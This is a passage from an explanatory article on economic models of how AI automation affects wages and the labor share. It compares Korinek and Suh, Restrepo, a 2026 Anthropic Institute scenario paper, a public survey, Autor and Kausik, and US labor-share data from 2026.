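| Computing power built for the new tasks | Wage | Return on computing power | Return on other capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.34 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.76 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At first, a unit of computing power replaces a worker and earns a worker's wage, almost nine times the return on other capital, so all new investment goes into computing power. Wages fall as displaced workers move into the remaining human tasks. At 0.34 units, no workers are left in the newly automated tasks. More computing power then complements labor instead of replacing it, so wages recover while the return on computing power drops sharply. From 0.76 units on, computing power earns the same return as other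 capital, and further investment of all kinds raises wages (Proposition 13).

High returns on computing power are temporary in the model, though Korinek and Suh warn that the adjustment may take a long time. Korinek also expects high returns on chips to be temporary. In 2024, an Nvidia GB200 cost around $60,000, and he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years.

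The recovery in wages depends on the size of the burst. In this example, if the automated share jumped above about 87 percent, the wage would fall to 0.50 before computing power had displaced every worker from the new tasks. Wages would then recover only if total capital grew enough to make labor scarce again, as in the bout-of-automation scenario.

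## What later models, a survey and labor market data say

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Economists have since reached less pessimistic conclusions about wages, partly by asking a different question. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist, has served on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

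He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when that work expands too or its price rises without limit. Producing food and energy, running logistics and doing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

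In his model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people could do one kind of bottleneck work, the number of people would limit its supply while computers expanded the supply of everything else. Its price would rise until automating it became profitable. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. A very large country that trades with a small one can end up producing both goods, and computers play the role of the large country. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where wages are too low to justify using computing power instead.

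With one type of worker and only bottleneck work, output ends up as

Y = A(Q + cL)

where Q is total computing power, L is the number of workers and c is the computing power it takes to replace one worker in the most computation-heavy work that he or she can do. A worker earns Ac, the value of the computing power saved. Korinek and Suh's labor-abundant region has the same form, Y = A(K + L), because they define a unit of capital as the amount that replaces one unit of labor.

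The labor share is cL/(Q + cL), which tends to zero as computing power grows, but the decline could be slow. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers combined. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. Computing power would have to double about 23 times before the labor share in this formula fell to 1 percent.

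### Why Restrepo's wages rise and Korinek and Suh's collapse

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy with no computing power. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wage. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already be adding at least as much where they are.

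Restrepo's result that AGI leaves total wages at least as high as they were before any automation also holds in Korinek and Suh's basic model. Their wage is 0.50 before any automation, reaches 1.40 when machines already do 61 percent of tasks, and then collapses back to 0.50. The result therefore doesn't imply that wages would be as high as they are today.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*. They say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they add to output. Restrepo assumes that workers are paid the full amount they add.

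His proof also requires labor and computing power to be the only scarce resources. If production needs land or minerals, people in the AGI-free zone must compete with the AGI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's fixed-factor extension, for example, if M is 1, the wage is 0.45 before any automation but settles at 0.14 once growth ends. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But the rents would help only workers who own land.

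Wages also depend on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation on the path to AGI. If computing power is the limit, firms automate a task only once doing so is worth the computing power, and total wages rise smoothly. If algorithms are the limit, workers earn a premium for tasks that firms would like to automate but can't, and they lose it abruptly when the last of those tasks can be automated. Korinek and Suh's labor-scarce region resembles the second case, because firms there would use machines for more tasks if they could.

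Thompson and colleagues think that computing power could be a serious constraint. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They also cite an estimate that, for computer vision, employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But by their figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. That makes it harder to predict which constraint will bind.

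They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Partly for this reason, automated research speeds up growth in his model but doesn't make it explode. Growth does explode in Korinek and Suh's extension, where higher output allows more investment in capital.

### A model of the years to 2030

In September 2026, Korinek published a new model with Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells the technology in question. One of the paper's main inputs is a measure of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude at work.

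The new model keeps σ at 0.5 but drops several of Korinek and Suh's simplifications. In it, AI can assist workers as well as replace them, automation can create new tasks for people, and people who lose their jobs need time to find others. AI in the model affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of US workers.

The three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the work people did in 2024, weighted by pay. They differ in what happens by the start of 2030:

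| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
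| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages for non-cognitive work rise because demand for it grows with the economy and displaced office workers are slow to move into it. In the extreme scenario, almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

The split between lost pay and lost jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. In the main version, cognitive wages each year close half of their gap with the level that would employ everyone. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent below its no-AI path, with hardly any extra unemployment. If they adjusted very slowly, pay would be 3 percent above that path and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Korinek and Suh's model includes only the loss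 of pay, but in a real economy the first signs of trouble could appear in employment.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost exactly what it would be without AI. Total labor income is the labor share multiplied by output, so if output without AI is 1, workers receive 0.60 without AI and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 in the extreme scenario. People with jobs earn 9.7 percent more on average, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Nearly all the additional output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI.

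The economist Alex Tabarrok's central point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) is that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one would require a net transfer to workers as a group. But Korinek and his coauthors stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics, and a ten-year version relies much more heavily on the assumption that people will still do physical work.

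Some workers also lose a lot of income even when total income holds steady. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Tabarrok thinks this is more manageable than it looks, partly because young people can choose other occupations as older workers retire. He also proposes shifting taxes from labor to consumption. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would reduce the burden on workers by 2.75 percent of GDP, but much of that relief would go to people whose wages had just risen by a third.

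Multiplying the labor share by output also shows how wages can collapse. In the earlier example with fixed capital, labor income peaks at 0.71 × 2.00 = 1.42 and then falls to 0.18 × 2.80 = 0.50. Output can grow fast enough to make up for the falling labor share while many human tasks remain, but not near full automation. The economy is still far from full automation even in the extreme scenario, where AI has fully taken over only 27 percent of the work people did in 2024 and none of the physical work.

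Wages in the new model depend on how much capital grows, as they do in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and saving. The model assumes that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in the return on capital. If it rose by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent below its no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* justifies the value of 3 by noting that investors worldwide finance computing power and that firms can build it in a year or two, but that value implies more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide.

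The model also leaves out the link between growth and the return that savers require. Under Korinek and Suh's consumption rule, lasting growth of 15 percent would require capital to earn about 45 percent a year before depreciation, but in the extreme scenario it earns about 13 percent. Korinek and his coauthors acknowledge that adding this link could raise the return substantially, which would leave less for wages. The gain in average wages is therefore much less certain than the fall in the labor share. In every version they tested, the labor share ends up between 41 and 49 percent.

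### What US adults expect

The same authors surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

About a quarter of survey respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52 percent expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

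The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The median answer for finding a job in a new occupation was about eight months, compared with three for a normal job search. When the authors entered each person's answers into the model, the median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above its no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6 percent.

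The survey didn't ask about GDP or unemployment, so these results are not public forecasts of either. They also cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, a minority of the sample. The survey gives some idea of which inputs the public finds plausible, but it can't test whether the model's predictions from those inputs are right.

### Whether more automation would still raise US wages

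In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation would raise average wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker. Above that share, automation raises wages while lowering labor's share of income. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labor share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, raises wages by 2.4 percent. They also estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

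Korinek and Suh's model works the same way. With σ at 0.5, their formulas give a wage-maximizing labor share of 71 percent with 4.6 units of capital per worker, 65 percent with 10 and 55 percent with 100. Their simulated economy starts with 4.6 units and a labor share of 66 percent, so it is already past the wage peak, whereas Autor and Kausik place the real economy well before it.

Much of this disagreement comes from the units in which capital is measured. When σ is close to 1, as Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, the wage-maximizing labor share is roughly 1/ln(k), where k is capital per unit of labor. Korinek and Suh's k of 4.6 gives 66 percent. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars per hour of work, and their estimate implies a k of roughly 200, which gives 19 percent. Measuring the same capital in cents would give about 10 percent. The relevant quantity is how many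 workers the existing capital could replace if machines could do every task, and neither paper measures it.

Autor and Kausik also point out that their result assumes competition. If the labor share falls because firms gain market power, they would expect wages to fall too. Their US data end in 2019, so they can't show whether AI has changed the relationship.

### US pay and employment in 2026

US workers received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the previous low, 53.7 percent, came one quarter earlier. Over the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose by 2.2 percent while real hourly compensation fell by 0.1 percent.

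The labor share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and labor costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. A broader Commerce Department measure, which covers employees' pay and benefits in the whole economy, stood at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which this measure is below half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

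AI can explain only a small part of the long decline in the labor share. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr noted that the share was between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001. With the Anthropic Institute model's inputs for mid-2026, AI automation would have lowered the share by less than one percentage point since 2024. Inflation explains some of the weakness in real pay. Hourly compensation rose 3.7 percent over the year to the second quarter, but consumer prices rose slightly faster.

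AI investment may also be holding wages down before AI replaces many workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centers is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing, which employ many more people. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. Korinek and Suh's extension on specialized capital has a similar phase, in which all new investment goes into computing power and wages fall for a time.

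Employment shows less sign of AI's effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes AI's labor market effects so far as "relatively muted", despite rapid growth in use, and calls the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI mixed. Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2 percent over the year to the second quarter.

These figures don't fit Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, which puts the wage collapse in about 2027 if it starts in March 2024. In that scenario, machines would have been doing 78 percent of tasks by mid-2026. Even if capital had grown by 30 percent, the formulas put wages about 25 percent below their starting level and output more than 50 percent above it. Real pay barely changed over the latest year. Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business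 productivity up 2.1 percent*, matching its average rate since 1947. For wages to collapse in 2027, automation would have to speed up far more abruptly than it does in the scenario.

The slower scenarios are harder to tell apart. Flat wages and a falling labor share look like the early years of baseline AGI, but output in that scenario grows by at least 4 percent a year from the start, and US nonfarm business output grew by only 2.5 percent. Business as usual fits output growth better, but wages in that scenario grow nearly as fast as output.

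Current data can't distinguish between the three newer scenarios either, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and his coauthors think it may become clear within a year or two which one the economy is following.
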